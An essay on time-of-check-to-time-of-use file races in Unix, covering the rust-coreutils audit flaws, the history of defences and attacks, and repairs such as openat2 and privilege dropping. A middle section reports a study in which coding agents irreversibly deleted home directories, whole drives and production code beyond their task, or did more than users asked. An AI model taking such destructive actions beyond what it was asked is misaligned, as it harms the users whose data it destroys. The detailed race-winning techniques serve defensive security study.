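Ubuntu then paid the security company Zellic to examine uutils. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports 113 issues from two rounds between December 2025 and March 2026. Coopersmith (2026), in *Security audit of rust-coreutils*, says that seven of the 73 findings in the first round were critical. Many of the findings did not involve file names. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils CVEs*, lists the 44 flaws that received CVE numbers, at least eight of which are TOCTOU races.

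| Command | What it did | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| cp | checked that a file was not a link, then opened it by name | a user swaps in a link, and root copies a secret file |
| install | deleted the old file, then created a new one without exclusive creation | a user adds a link in between, and root overwrites its target |
| mkfifo | created a named pipe, then set its permissions by name | root changes the permissions of another file |
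| rm | refused to delete "/" but compared only the text | a link to "/" passes the test |
| rm | refused to delete "." but accepted "./" | rm empties the current directory |

The mkfifo flaw closely resembles one found in GNU's version in 2005. Funk, who helps develop the GNU commands, admits to perhaps overestimating the practical danger, but a trace on a fully updated Ubuntu 26.04 machine showed mkfifo making both calls.

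The two rm flaws in the table require neither a race nor an attacker. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35349* (2026) says that rm should have identified the root directory by its device and inode numbers. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35363* (2026) says that rm reported "Invalid input" after emptying the current directory, so a user might not realise in time that anything was gone.

Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of cp, mv and rm in 26.04 because of the remaining races. In September, Rudra (2026) reported in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that version 26.10 would move all three to Rust. The developers had fixed the races by then, according to a report that Holwerda (2026) quotes in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026), uutils had limited its defence against link races to Linux, leaving macOS and FreeBSD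 exposed.

### When coding agents delete the wrong directory

Coding agents also write and run clean-up commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The total excludes duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

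They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. Excluding reports that lacked the relevant information, 39% of the 207 incidents and attacks involved deletion and 42% caused harm outside the project.

Several deletions resemble the Unix failures, although nobody had set a trap.

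| What the agent was trying to delete | Why the command reached something else | What the user lost |
|---|---|---|
| a file named "~" | the shell read the unescaped name as the home directory | the home directory |
| the contents of a build directory | the shell lost track of its current directory after an interruption | files in the main project directory |
| a directory inside a project | PowerShell, a Windows shell, read square brackets in the path as a pattern | the whole F: drive |
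| one folder in a workspace | several Windows shells in turn interpreted the command | the whole workspace |
| extra working copies of a project | the deletion followed junctions, a Windows form of directory link | folders in the user's Windows profile |

The tilde and square-bracket cases are parsing errors, like a space in a name passed to xargs. The junctions acted like the link in the Rust rm flaw, but they were already there, so the failure did not depend on a race. The agents used the developer's own access on the wrong files. They were not confused deputies, because no one without access was directing them.

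In other cases the agent wrote the wrong path itself. One agent added the home directory as an extra argument to rm. Another deleted a whole tree of local folders, including months of production code in directories next to the project. A command with broken quotation marks removed more than 350 GB from a D: drive, even though the user had switched on protection for deleted files and for files outside the project.

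Zhong and colleagues do not count how many deletions began with a misread path. Their closest category, "incorrect tool use", contains 27 of the 290 reports but also covers other mistakes. A separate category of 50 reports covers agents that understood the task but did more than the user wanted.

The reports are good evidence that these accidents happen and that they can destroy data far from the project. They cannot show how often the accidents happen, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble, and people who lose files are more likely to write about it. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but this does not mean Claude Code is more dangerous, since the products differ in how many people use them and where their users complain.

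The causes of these losses are also less certain than the losses themselves. One agent deleted files in a user's home directory, but the logs did not contain the exact command, so nobody could check whether the shell had expanded a path or the model had written the wrong path.

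## How reliably can an attacker win the race?

Many of the attacks described so far depend on changing a file name in the gap between two system calls, which programmers often assumed was too short to matter. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) listed 224 pairs of file calls that could lead to such an attack, but they described these flaws as hard to exploit because the attacker's code has to run within a window that usually lasts only milliseconds.

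The gap is even shorter between access() and open(), the pair of calls that made xterm unsafe. Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) found in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* that the two calls together took about 3 microseconds on Linux and 8 on FreeBSD. But Alice can run a setuid program as often as she likes, and a failed attempt usually does her no harm.

### How often does a simple attack succeed?

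A year before Borisov and colleagues, Dean and Hu (2004) measured an attacker's odds of winning the race. For *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, they wrote a small setuid program that called access() and then open(), and attacked it on four machines.

| Machine | Attempts | Successes | Successes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC with one processor, Linux | 1,500,000 | 1 | 0.7 |
| PC with one processor, FreeBSD | 1,000,000 | 14 | 14 |
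| Sun from the early 1990s, one processor | 1,000,000 | 1,316 | 1,316 |
| Sun with two processors | 1,000,000 | 117,573 | 117,573 |

On a machine with one processor, Alice's program can act in the gap only if the kernel pauses the setuid program there. Unix kernels let a process run for tens of milliseconds at a time, an interval that changed little over the decades. A faster processor runs far more instructions in that time, so a pause rarely falls between two particular calls. With two processors, both programs can run at once, so Alice does not have to wait for a pause.

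These results depended on careful tuning. In their first experiments on the PCs, Dean and Hu had no successes. But even a success rate of 14 in a million can be enough for an attacker who wants root access, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. The FreeBSD test took about 13 hours, so the attack succeeded roughly once an hour.

Dean and Hu also briefly tried attacking files stored on another machine and saw "substantial numbers of successes", an early sign that slow storage helps the attacker. They did not pursue this, partly because such files are rarely the most sensitive and partly because they thought their colleagues would object to days of attacks on the file servers.

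### Why more checks do not solve the problem

An obvious response is to check more often. Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of checks can make the program safe if three assumptions hold:

1. The program can find out whether its user may open a file only by asking about the file's name.
2. No call both checks permission and returns a descriptor, or some other fixed reference to the file, in one operation.
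3. The attacker can win every race.

Suppose the program checks and opens the file twice, then compares the two files it opened.

| Call | Where Alice makes the name lead | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| access() | her own file | she has permission |
| open() | the password file | the file's inode number |
| access() | her own file | she has permission |
| open() | the password file | the inode number is the same as before |

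Alice switches the name just before and just after each check, so every check finds her own file and every other call finds the password file. However many calls the program adds, it never gets contradictory results. The same argument applies to other pairs of calls, as long as no single call can check something and acquire it at the same time.

The first assumption is reasonable even though a program can open a file and then read its permission bits through the descriptor, because those bits do not settle whether Alice may read the file. If the file is readable by everyone but lies in a private directory, she cannot reach it, and the descriptor does not show the permissions of the directories leading to the file.

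Dean and Hu wanted a portable solution, so the theorem does not cover kernel changes or switching user IDs, neither of which is portable.

### Fifteen races in a row

Dean and Hu then dropped the third assumption. A real attacker wins some races and loses others, so they designed a program that Alice could fool only by winning many in a row.

The program calls access() and open() once, then repeats the pair k times. After each repetition it compares the device and inode numbers of the newly opened file with those of the first one, and it gives up if they differ. Alice therefore needs every access() to find her own file and every open() to find the password file. The program makes 2k + 2 calls in all, and she must switch the name in each of the 2k + 1 gaps between them. If she wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, her chance of winning them all is about

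p × p × … × p = p<sup>2k+1</sup>

Dean and Hu suggested k = 7, which means 15 races. Using the highest rate they measured, p = 0.1176, the result is 0.1176<sup>15</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. That is one success in 88 trillion attempts. At 20 hours per million attempts, Alice would wait about 200,000 years on average. (Dean and Hu put the chance below 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is slightly too optimistic for their own two-processor machine.)

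The program's work grows only in proportion to k, while the attacker's grows exponentially. Dean and Hu compared this to cryptography, where each extra bit in a key doubles the number of guesses. But the benefit depends heavily on p.

| k | Races to win | Chance if p = 0.1176 | Chance if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 8.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 in 615 | 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 in 3.2 million | 93% |
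| 7 | 15 | 1 in 88 trillion | 86% |
| 100 | 201 | less than 1 in 10<sup>186</sup> | 13% |

The researchers never saw an attack succeed with one extra round (k = 1), so they could not measure the effect of further rounds directly. Instead they made the races easy to win by having the program pause after each call. When all the pauses were the same length, the attacker could synchronize with the program and won nearly every time, even with several rounds. When the pauses varied at random, successes on Linux fell from 99,992 in 100,000 attempts with no extra rounds to 43,479 with one and 550 with five.

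Dean and Hu recognised that the greatest threat to their scheme was an attacker who stayed in step with the program, so they recommended random delays. They considered whether the times that Unix records for each file might reveal the program's progress, but dismissed this because the times were accurate only to a second. They also expected that open() would almost never have to wait for the disk, because the access() call just before it would have loaded the same directories into memory.

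### Slowing the program down and watching it

Borisov and colleagues found ways around both expectations. When the kernel needs a directory that is not in memory, it suspends the program while it reads the directory from disk. The researchers gave the program a path through long chains of nested directories joined by symbolic links, a structure they called a maze. Linux limits the length of a path and the number of links in it, but a single path could still lead through more than 80,000 directories, with over 300 MB of data to read. The program had to wait if even one of those directories was not in memory.

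Each call went through a different maze, so access() did not load the directories that open() would need.

With the maze, Alice also no longer had to act within a few microseconds. Once the kernel has passed a link near the beginning of the path, she can point that link somewhere else without affecting the call in progress, and the next call will follow the new route. She can therefore change the link for open() while the kernel is still resolving the rest of the path for access(). A single disk read gave her several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than she would otherwise have had.

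The researchers used the file times that Dean and Hu had dismissed to find out when each call had started. Unix normally recorded when someone last followed a symbolic link. If a link had not been followed for a while, a change in its recorded time showed that the program had just followed it, even if times were recorded only in whole seconds. Random delays no longer helped, because Alice could wait for the recorded time to change instead of guessing when the next call would come.

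The researchers also devised and attacked a stronger version of the defence. In each round, the program chose at random whether to call access() or open(), so Alice could not tell which file to offer until the call had begun. Solaris let any user see which system call another process was making. On Linux and FreeBSD, access() temporarily changed one of the process's user IDs, and other users could see the change. Since the program was still working through the maze, Alice had time to set the last link to suit the call.

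| Defence | Linux: wins in 100 trials | Solaris | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 7 | 98 | 100 | 92 |
| k = 100 | 22 | 83 | 100 |
| k = 100, calls in random order | 19 | 77 | 88 |
| k = 1,000 | 83 | no result given | no result given |

A hundred trials are too few to compare the three systems closely, but they are enough to reject a prediction of one success in 88 trillion. The researchers left out some of Dean and Hu's optional measures, such as giving the program a higher priority, and did not expect them to make a difference.

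By the formula, 22 wins in 100 at k = 100 correspond to an average success rate of about 99.2% in each of 201 races, and the 83 wins at k = 1,000 correspond to about 99.99%. The races were also no longer independent, because the arrangement that helped Alice in one helped her in all the others.

Linux resisted the attack better with 100 rounds than with 1,000. The mazes had 400 directories each in the 100-round test and 7,000 each in the 1,000-round test, so the length of the lookup evidently mattered more than the number of rounds. Adding rounds also made the defense slower. On Linux, 100 rounds took 393 microseconds, while starting a separate process to open the file with the user's own identity took 135.

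Alan Hu conceded on a personal web page that Borisov and colleagues had "beautifully and thoroughly demolished" the scheme. Hu added that the theory was still valid but depended on the attacker having a real chance of losing the race.

There were already reasons to doubt that assumption. Blaxell claimed in 1995 to be able to make one of lpr's checking calls last about 30 seconds. Two years later, as Borisov and colleagues note, David Mazières and Frans Kaashoek pointed out that an attacker could slow name lookups by filling a directory with files.

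### Checking one name at a time

In 2008, Tsafrir, Hertz, David Wagner and colleagues tried to rescue the idea in *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*. Wagner had helped to break the first version. They observed that a maze works because each call resolves the whole path. The program therefore returns to any given directory only after going through all the others, and Alice controls how long the path is.

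Their program resolves the path itself, one name at a time, and finishes all its checks on each name before moving to the next. With two visits to each name in /projects/logs/run.txt, the order changes as follows.

| Method | Order of lookups |
|---|---|
| Dean and Hu | /, projects, logs, run.txt, /, projects, logs, run.txt |
| Tsafrir and colleagues | /, /, projects, projects, logs, logs, run.txt, run.txt |

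The program handles each name in four steps:

1. It examines the name with lstat(), which does not follow a symbolic link.
2. If the name belongs to a link, the program reads the path inside the link and works through that path in the same way.
3. Otherwise it calls access() and open() on this one name and confirms that it opened the file it had examined. It repeats the examination, the two calls and the comparison k times.
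4. If the file is a directory, the program enters it through the descriptor and takes the next name.

Alice can still replace the file with a link to a maze after the first step. But lstat() does not follow the link into the maze, and the program stops if it finds a link where there was none before. She therefore has to put the original file back before each check, then switch to the link again.

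To test this, the researchers gave the attacker an advantage that no real attacker would have. Just before taking each step, the defending program announced it through memory that both programs could read. The researchers ran up to six attackers at once on five machines with two to eight processors and varied how long the attacker waited before each switch, which made 2,904 runs per machine.

Even so, the attacker won at most about 6% of rounds. If p is the chance of winning a whole round and t is the time that a round takes, the average time needed to win k rounds in succession is roughly

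t × (1/p)<sup>k</sup>

With a 5% chance of winning and rounds of two milliseconds, for example, seven wins in a row would take about 30 days. On the weakest of the five machines, an IBM system running AIX, Tsafrir and colleagues estimated a little over a month for k = 7, more than 2.5 years for k = 8 and more than 53 years for k = 9. Slowing the program down also hurt the attacker somewhat, because each attempt then took longer.

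The results for files stored on another machine were less comforting.

| Machine | k = 9, local disk | k = 9, over the network | k = 10, over the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III, Linux | about 100 billion years | 0.8 years | 5.8 years |
| UltraSPARC, Solaris | about 1,000 years | 2.6 years | 21 years |
| Power4, AIX | 53 years | about 100 billion years | about 10 trillion years |
| Intel Core 2 Duo, Linux | about 100 million years | 129 years | about 1,000 years |

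Tsafrir and colleagues concluded that the network did not greatly change which value of k to choose. That seems to understate the network's effect, because the Pentium machine went from the safest in the table to the least safe when only the location of its files changed. An administrator therefore could not have inferred the machine's safety from the program or the processor.

The researchers said their defence was robust on the assumption that attackers could not "systematically and consistently slow down" a program that looked up one name at a time. The test gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the program's progress, but only the known ways of delaying it.

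### Making a single name slow to find

In *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2009), Xiang Cai, Yuwei Gui and Rob Johnson described another way to delay the victim program. Their attack did not need a long path, as the maze attack did, because it made the kernel slow to find even one name.

A kernel remembers recently used names in a table of many short lists. It uses a formula to assign each name to a list, so it normally searches only a few entries. But someone who knows the formula can create many files whose names all belong to the same list. The kernel then has to search through them whenever it looks for another name in that list.

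If the kernel needs 0.1 microseconds to compare two names, searching a list with two entries takes 0.2 microseconds. If Alice adds 50,000 names to that list, the search takes 5 milliseconds, more than a thousand times as long as access() and open() together took on the Linux machine in 2005. Tsafrir and colleagues had tried attacks from a directory with tens of thousands of files and found no significant effect, probably because ordinary names spread across the table.

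Cai and colleagues defeated the 2008 defence with this method. Because the defence looked up one name at a time, Alice could no longer delay it with a long path, but the new attack made each lookup slow. Their techniques worked on several Unix systems, with one or more processors, and did not depend on a slow disk.

Cai and colleagues also used the attack against a kernel defence that Eugene Tsyrklevich and Bennet Yee published in 2003. The defence suspended any process it detected interfering with another's pair of file calls. Cai and colleagues argued that any such detector gives imperfect protection unless it has a model of the program it protects. The argument also applies to RaceGuard, which had no such model.

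### What the probability leaves out

A defence that relies on the attacker's bad luck assumes that the attacker cannot influence the timing. The formula p<sup>2k+1</sup> is correct if p stays well below 1 and one win does not make the next more likely. Dean and Hu measured p for one attack program on particular machines, then treated it as a property of those machines. But p also depended on the path Alice supplied and on what she could observe.

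The comparison with cryptography fails here because the attacker in a file race shares the disk, the processor and the kernel's tables with the program under attack, and on Unix she often supplies the path as well. A cryptographic key is hard to guess because its owner chooses it at random and keeps it secret, and slowing down the owner's computer does not normally make guessing easier. The random delays in Dean and Hu's program were somewhat like a secret, but the attacker could tell when each one ended because the program then made its next call.

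Later work treats control over timing as an ordinary part of an attack. *Defense and Attack Techniques Against File-Based TOCTOU Vulnerabilities*, a systematic review by Raducu et al., notes that an attacker can widen the gap between check and use by overloading the machine or choosing particular inputs. *Windows Exploitation Techniques* (2025), from Google's Project Zero security research team, describes the same approach to the names that the Windows kernel uses for its internal objects, which can also pass through symbolic links. The attacker tries to make a lookup as slow as possible, since a delay of one or two seconds would make a race easy to win. Coding agents can leave gaps of seconds between two actions without anyone slowing them down.

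The work on resolving paths one name at a time did lead to a method that does not depend on luck. Tsafrir and colleagues pointed out that a program that opens each directory in turn can read the directory's owner and permission bits through the descriptor, then work out for itself whether the user may go further. Alice gains nothing by switching the name afterwards, however slow the lookup is. Their second paper, *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, takes up this approach.

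This does not contradict Dean and Hu's theorem, which assumed that a program could learn about the user's permission only through the file's name. The check is sufficient if the program reads the permission bits of every directory on the path, as well as those of the file itself, and applies the same rules as the kernel. On a system that also uses access lists or other restrictions, a program that checked only the permission bits could reach a different answer from the kernel's about the user's access, and because it runs as root, it would still be able to open the file.

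## Which repairs remove the flaw, and which only narrow it?

Dean and Hu proposed extra rounds of checks, but these left both causes of the attack in place. The program still looked up the same name several times, and it still opened the file with more privileges than its user had. A repair that removes either cause works no matter how much the attacker slows each lookup.

### Look up the name once

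A descriptor stays tied to the file a program opened, so the program can open a file once and then use only calls that take the descriptor: fstat() to examine the file, fchmod() to change its permissions and fchown() to change its owner. Sendmail's developers used fchmod() this way in their repair. Every step then acts on the same file, but it may be the wrong one. Calling fstat() would not have revealed that Alice had replaced her mailbox with a link, because open() follows the link and binmail's descriptor would have referred to the password file.

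The protection ends as soon as the program uses the name again, as xterm would have done if it had called access() after open(). Bishop calls the belief behind that repair "mistaken and seductive". open() attaches the file to a single descriptor, though it seems to attach it to the whole process.

One program can also hand another a descriptor instead of a name. Early kernels that supported setuid scripts passed a name, which created a race. The kernel opened the script to read its first line, which names the interpreter, and started the interpreter with the script owner's authority. The interpreter then opened the script again by name, but Alice could have put a different script there in the meantime. Tsyrklevich and Yee (2003), in *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses*, report that about ten years passed before anyone noticed this race in BSD. Later BSD kernels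 gave the interpreter a name such as /dev/fd/3, which leads to the script the kernel already has open. No other process can redirect that name.

### Bishop's proposals and what systems adopted

In 1995 many system calls had no version that took a file descriptor, and Bishop proposed adding them. The most important was faccess(), which would work like access() but check the file that the program had already opened. A user's right to reach a file also depends on the directories above it, and the proposal does not settle which path the kernel should use when a file has hard links in both a private directory and a public one. Linux and other systems now have faccessat(), but it normally takes a name within an open directory, and that name can still be made to refer to a different file before the program opens it.

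Bishop's second proposal was O_ACCESS, a new way of opening a file that would tie a descriptor to it without requesting read or write access. If the file did not exist, the kernel would reserve the name, and the program could then turn the reserved entry into a file, a directory or a queue. A program that wanted to create a directory and give it to Alice would look up the name once, then make the directory and change its owner through the descriptor. Bishop insisted that this had to happen in the kernel, because a library function would make the same separate calls internally and programmers would wrongly trust it to be indivisible.

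Linux later adopted something similar for files that already exist. According to the Linux *open(2)* man page, the O_PATH flag, available since 2.6.39, returns a descriptor that marks a place in the file system. Opening a file this way requires no permission on the file itself. The program can examine the file with fstat() or use a directory as the starting point for other calls, but it cannot read or write through the descriptor, and fchmod() and fchown() fail on it. O_PATH does not reserve unused names.

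For temporary files, Linux 3.11 went further than Bishop had by adding the O_TMPFILE flag, which creates a file with no name. Alice therefore has nothing to predict and nowhere to put a link. The program can fill the file and set its owner and permissions before giving it a name. Only some file systems support this.

### One path, one directory at a time

The simplest flag for guarding against symbolic links is O_NOFOLLOW, which began in FreeBSD and became part of POSIX in 2008. It makes open() fail if the last name in the path is a symbolic link. The kernel still follows links in the earlier names, so a program that opens /srv/alice/logs/run.txt with this flag is safe from a link at "run.txt" but not one at "logs".

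A program can close this gap with openat(), which takes a descriptor for a directory and looks up a name starting from that directory. Suppose a service that runs as root writes a log for every project. Root owns /srv, while Alice owns /srv/alice and everything in it. The service opens the log's path one name at a time, with O_NOFOLLOW at each step.

| Step | Starts from | Name it looks up | If Alice has already put a symbolic link there | If she changes the name afterwards |
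|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the top directory | srv | she cannot, because root owns the top directory | she cannot |
| 2 | the descriptor for /srv | alice | she cannot, because root owns /srv | she cannot |
| 3 | the descriptor for /srv/alice | logs | the call fails | the service stays in the directory it opened |
| 4 | the descriptor for logs | run.txt | the call fails | the service writes to the file it opened |

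No step repeats an earlier lookup, so how long each step takes does not matter. The uutils developers repaired their recursive rm on the same principle. Related calls such as unlinkat() and renameat() let a program delete or rename an entry in a directory it holds open.

None of the four steps stops a hard link. If run.txt is a second name for the password file, the last call opens it as root because it is an ordinary file. The walk also does not check whether Alice may write to the file, so the service needs to check the permissions during the walk, as Tsafrir and colleagues did, or open the file with Alice's privileges.

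The name ".." can also undo the protection, because the kernel looks it up again each time, like any other name. Tsyrklevich and Yee describe a 2002 flaw in GNU rm, which entered each subdirectory, emptied it and used ".." to climb back. Suppose root is deleting /tmp/a and rm has reached /tmp/a/b/c when Alice moves c into /tmp. When rm climbs one level, it arrives in /tmp instead of /tmp/a/b. When it climbs again, it reaches the top directory, /, and goes on deleting there. The developers fixed this by making rm compare the directories' inodes before and after each change of directory.

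### Rules for the whole path

Walking a path by hand takes several calls, and with O_NOFOLLOW it rejects every symbolic link, including the many harmless ones that administrators use. Linux 5.6 added a call, openat2(), that lets a program state its rules once. The kernel applies them while it resolves the path, which leaves no gap between a check and a use. Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)* describes three rules that matter here:

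- RESOLVE_BENEATH refuses any path that leaves the starting directory at any point. It also refuses paths and links that begin at the top directory.
- RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the starting directory as the top of the file system, for this one call.
- RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS refuses a symbolic link anywhere in the path.

The table below shows what happens when the logging service starts from /srv/alice and tries to open logs/run.txt. The fourth row assumes that Alice can choose the path herself.

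| What Alice prepares | O_NOFOLLOW only | RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "logs" is a link to "old/logs" in her project | opens the log | opens the log | opens the log | refuses |
| "logs" is a link to /etc | opens /etc/run.txt | refuses | looks for /srv/alice/etc/run.txt | refuses |
| "run.txt" is a link to /etc/passwd | refuses | refuses | looks for /srv/alice/etc/passwd | refuses |
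| the path is ../../etc/passwd | opens the password file | refuses | looks for /srv/alice/etc/passwd | opens the password file |
| "run.txt" is a hard link to the password file | opens the password file | opens the password file | opens the password file | opens the password file |

The kernel also deals with the trick that defeated GNU rm. If a path contains ".." and the kernel cannot rule out that a simultaneous change let the path escape, the call fails with an error indicating that the program can try again.

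These rules are hard to get right even inside a kernel. FreeBSD's earlier flag, O_BENEATH, had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that behaves like the Linux version. According to the Linux manual in February 2026, glibc, the usual C library, still had no ready-made function for openat2(), so programmers had to call the kernel directly. This may partly explain why many programs still check paths in less reliable ways.

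RESOLVE_BENEATH would not have protected Tymshare's billing file, (SYSX)BILL, because the file was in SYSX, the directory where the compiler had permission to write. The rule restricts names to one directory tree, but within that tree the program still uses its own authority on whatever file its user names.

### Open the file as the person who asked

Bishop's other repair leaves the race in place but opens the file without the program's extra privilege. The setuid program starts a second process, which sets its effective user ID to the real one and then opens the file. As in Blaxell's proposal for lpr, the kernel applies Alice's own permissions, so the program no longer needs access(). Bishop calls the remaining race "quite harmless", since Alice can only redirect the program to files she could have opened herself.

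Opening a file with a user's privileges removes the flaw when that user is the attacker. When root runs tcsh, the real user ID is already root's, so switching to it changes nothing. The program must also choose the right user. Bishop remarks that binmail could not have opened the password file with the attacker's privileges. But if Bob sends a message to Alice, binmail cannot deliver it as Bob, who can't write to her mailbox. It has to open the mailbox as Alice, and if she has replaced it with a link to the password file, the kernel will refuse to open it for writing.

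Some programs need root for the rest of their work. For these, Dean and Hu describe having a child process permanently give up its extra privileges, open the file and pass the descriptor back to the parent through a socket, a channel between processes. The parent can stay root, but it receives only a reference to one file, opened for reading or for writing as Alice's permissions allowed. Dean and Hu considered the overhead of starting a process the main drawback, but the fraction of a millisecond that Borisov and colleagues measured would hardly matter for a program that opens one log file.

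Dean and Hu thought the simplest repair would be an open() flag, O_RUID, to make the kernel check the real user ID. Linux's current list of flags does not include it. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) extended divided authority to whole services by running parts of one program at different levels of privilege.

### Giving up privilege completely

Switching identities has its own pitfalls. Chen and colleagues compared Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4 and found that setuid(), the oldest call for switching identities, did not behave the same on all three. On Linux and Solaris, it changed all three user IDs if the effective ID was root's, and otherwise changed only the effective ID. On FreeBSD, it always changed all three IDs. The table shows what happens when a program that Alice (user ID 1001) started calls setuid(1001).

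| Program | Real, effective and saved ID before | After, on Linux and Solaris | After, on FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| owned by root | 1001, 0, 0 | 1001, 1001, 1001 | 1001, 1001, 1001 |
| owned by root, after a temporary switch to Alice | 1001, 1001, 0 | 1001, 1001, 0 | 1001, 1001, 1001 |
| owned by "games" (50) | 1001, 50, 50 | 1001, 1001, 50 | 1001, 1001, 1001 |

In the last two rows, the call returns success but leaves the saved ID on Linux and Solaris set to the program's owner, so the process can take that identity back.

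A leftover saved ID does no harm while the program opens one file, because the kernel checks the effective ID. It becomes dangerous if Alice can take over the process, for example by using a memory error to run her own code. Sendmail had this weakness twice. Version 8.10.1 called setuid() to give up root for good, but a bug in Linux before 2.2.16 let the user who started sendmail make the call change only the effective ID. Later, sendmail ran with the authority of a special group instead of root, and called setgid() to give up that authority. Because the process no longer had root's user ID, the call left the privileged group in the saved group ID.

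Chen and colleagues recommend setresuid(), which sets each of the three user IDs explicitly and changes either all of them or none. A program should drop its groups before its user ID, because dropping them may require root. Afterwards it should read the IDs back and confirm that an attempt to become root again fails.

They also found a case on Linux in which all three IDs could belong to Alice while the process still opened files as root. Linux uses a separate filesystem user ID when opening files, and a bug in setresuid() sometimes failed to update it. Only a program that had explicitly set its filesystem ID could get into this state. The researchers found the bug with a program that tried the calls on every relevant combination of IDs, after reading the kernel source had proved slow and unreliable.

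### Suspend whoever interferes

Both kinds of repair require someone to change the vulnerable program. RaceGuard protected unmodified programs against temporary-file races, and Tsyrklevich and Yee later tried to protect them with an OpenBSD kernel module that covered more kinds of race. In most cases, their module paused the attacker's process instead of making the victim's call fail.

The module recorded the last operation on each file and the process that performed it. If one process called access() on a file and a different process then tried to delete or rename it, the module suspended the second process for two seconds, plus one second for each unit of the machine's current load. With a load of 3, Alice would wait five seconds before she could delete /tmp/X, and xterm would normally have opened it by then.

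The researchers wrote two sets of rules. One allowed everything except three dangerous sequences, such as access() followed by deletion, while the other forbade everything except the sequences they had seen in normal use. Both sets stopped all four attacks the researchers tried, which exploited access() followed by open(), recursive deletion, setuid scripts and temporary files.

| Test | Without the module | With the module | Increase |
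|---|---|---|---|
| one call to open() | 2.55 microseconds | 5.69 microseconds | 123% |
| one call to stat() | 3.28 microseconds | 3.38 microseconds | 3% |
| compiling the OpenBSD kernel | 427 seconds | 436 seconds | 2% |

The module ran for several weeks on a number of desktops and servers. After some early adjustments to the stricter rules, the researchers saw no false alarms. A false alarm would only have delayed a process. They also report that the module missed no attacks, but ordinary use is weak evidence of that, because they do not describe anyone attacking those machines.

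The delay was a guess about how long the victim would need, and the module did not check that the victim had finished. Cai and colleagues later exploited this by slowing the victim down. The module did nothing about links an attacker had planted in advance, and it missed a script that checked a file in one process and used it in another. It also had a small race of its own, because it resolved each name before the kernel resolved it again.

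### Checks that look in the wrong place

Programmers often choose an easier repair, testing the path before using it. Several cases from 2026 show how such a test can fail even without a race.

Isidoro Román (2026), in *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, describes a mistake in an open-source system for detecting network attacks. Its code resolved the path, replacing every symbolic link with its target, before checking whether the result was a symbolic link, so the check never found one. Reviewers read the code without noticing the mistake. A test exposed it by supplying a real link, which the program accepted.

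The repaired code calls lstat() on the original path before resolving it. Isidoro Román presents this as the only correct defence for sensitive files, but, like binmail in 1992, it checks a name that someone may change before the program opens the file. It also detects a link only at the end of the path. The project also ran its path checker on more than 280,000 generated inputs without a crash. Such tests can find mishandled text, but they would reveal a race only if something else were changing the files at the same time.

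Smarty, a template system for PHP websites, compared paths with a list of trusted directories as text, without resolving symbolic links. A link inside a trusted directory therefore passed the check, and Smarty read whatever file it led to. According to MITRE, version 5.8.2 resolves the links before comparing the paths.

ONNX, a widely used format for machine-learning models, shows why checking for symbolic links is not enough. A model can keep its large tables of numbers in separate files and refer to them by name. The loading function rejected symbolic links to stop a model from pulling in other files from the user's machine. But it accepted hard links, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) explains, because a hard link looks exactly like a regular file. Version 1.21.0 fixed the flaw.

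A hard link must be on the same file system as its target, so someone, or a program that unpacks the malicious model, has to create the link on the victim's machine before the attack can work. The original advisory leaves out this step when it warns that a single malicious model could silently steal secrets, although its severity rating reflects it, describing the attack as complex and dependent on an action by the user.

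The symbolic-link test had gaps too. OSV's *GHSA-p433-9wv8-28xj* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one way ONNX still followed symbolic links out of the model's directory. OSV's *ONNX symlink-following and path-traversal arbitrary file write* (2026) records a third flaw, in the saving function. The function checked whether a file existed, then opened the name without O_NOFOLLOW or exclusive creation, so a link planted in advance could make it add data to any file the user could write to.

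Even the advice on repairing these flaws was incomplete. Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink*, a copy of another ONNX advisory, includes sample code that opens the model's directory, opens the data file relative to it with O_NOFOLLOW, and uses fstat() to confirm that the file is a regular file. A comment calls this "race-safe", and the code does return the same file it checks. But if the model asks for weights/data.bin and "weights" is a symlink, the kernel still follows it. A hard link also passes the fstat() check because it is a regular file. According to ONNX's *External Data Security*, the project's own tests now include symlinks in parent directories and hard links, although it skips the link tests on Windows.

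A program can look for hard links by checking how many names a file has. But some tools create hard links to save disk space, so a strict test rejects harmless files. Alice can also delete her link just after the program opens it, and if the file had only one other name, fstat() then reports a single name. Opening the file as a different user would be more reliable, but ONNX has no extra privileges to drop because it runs as the victim, who is allowed to read the secret file.

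The strongest protection for a setuid program therefore combines repairs. The program opens the file once, with the requesting user's privileges and a restriction on where the path may lead, then uses the file descriptor for every later operation.

| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open once, then use fstat(), fchmod() and fchown() | a switch between later steps | the program may have opened the wrong file at the start |
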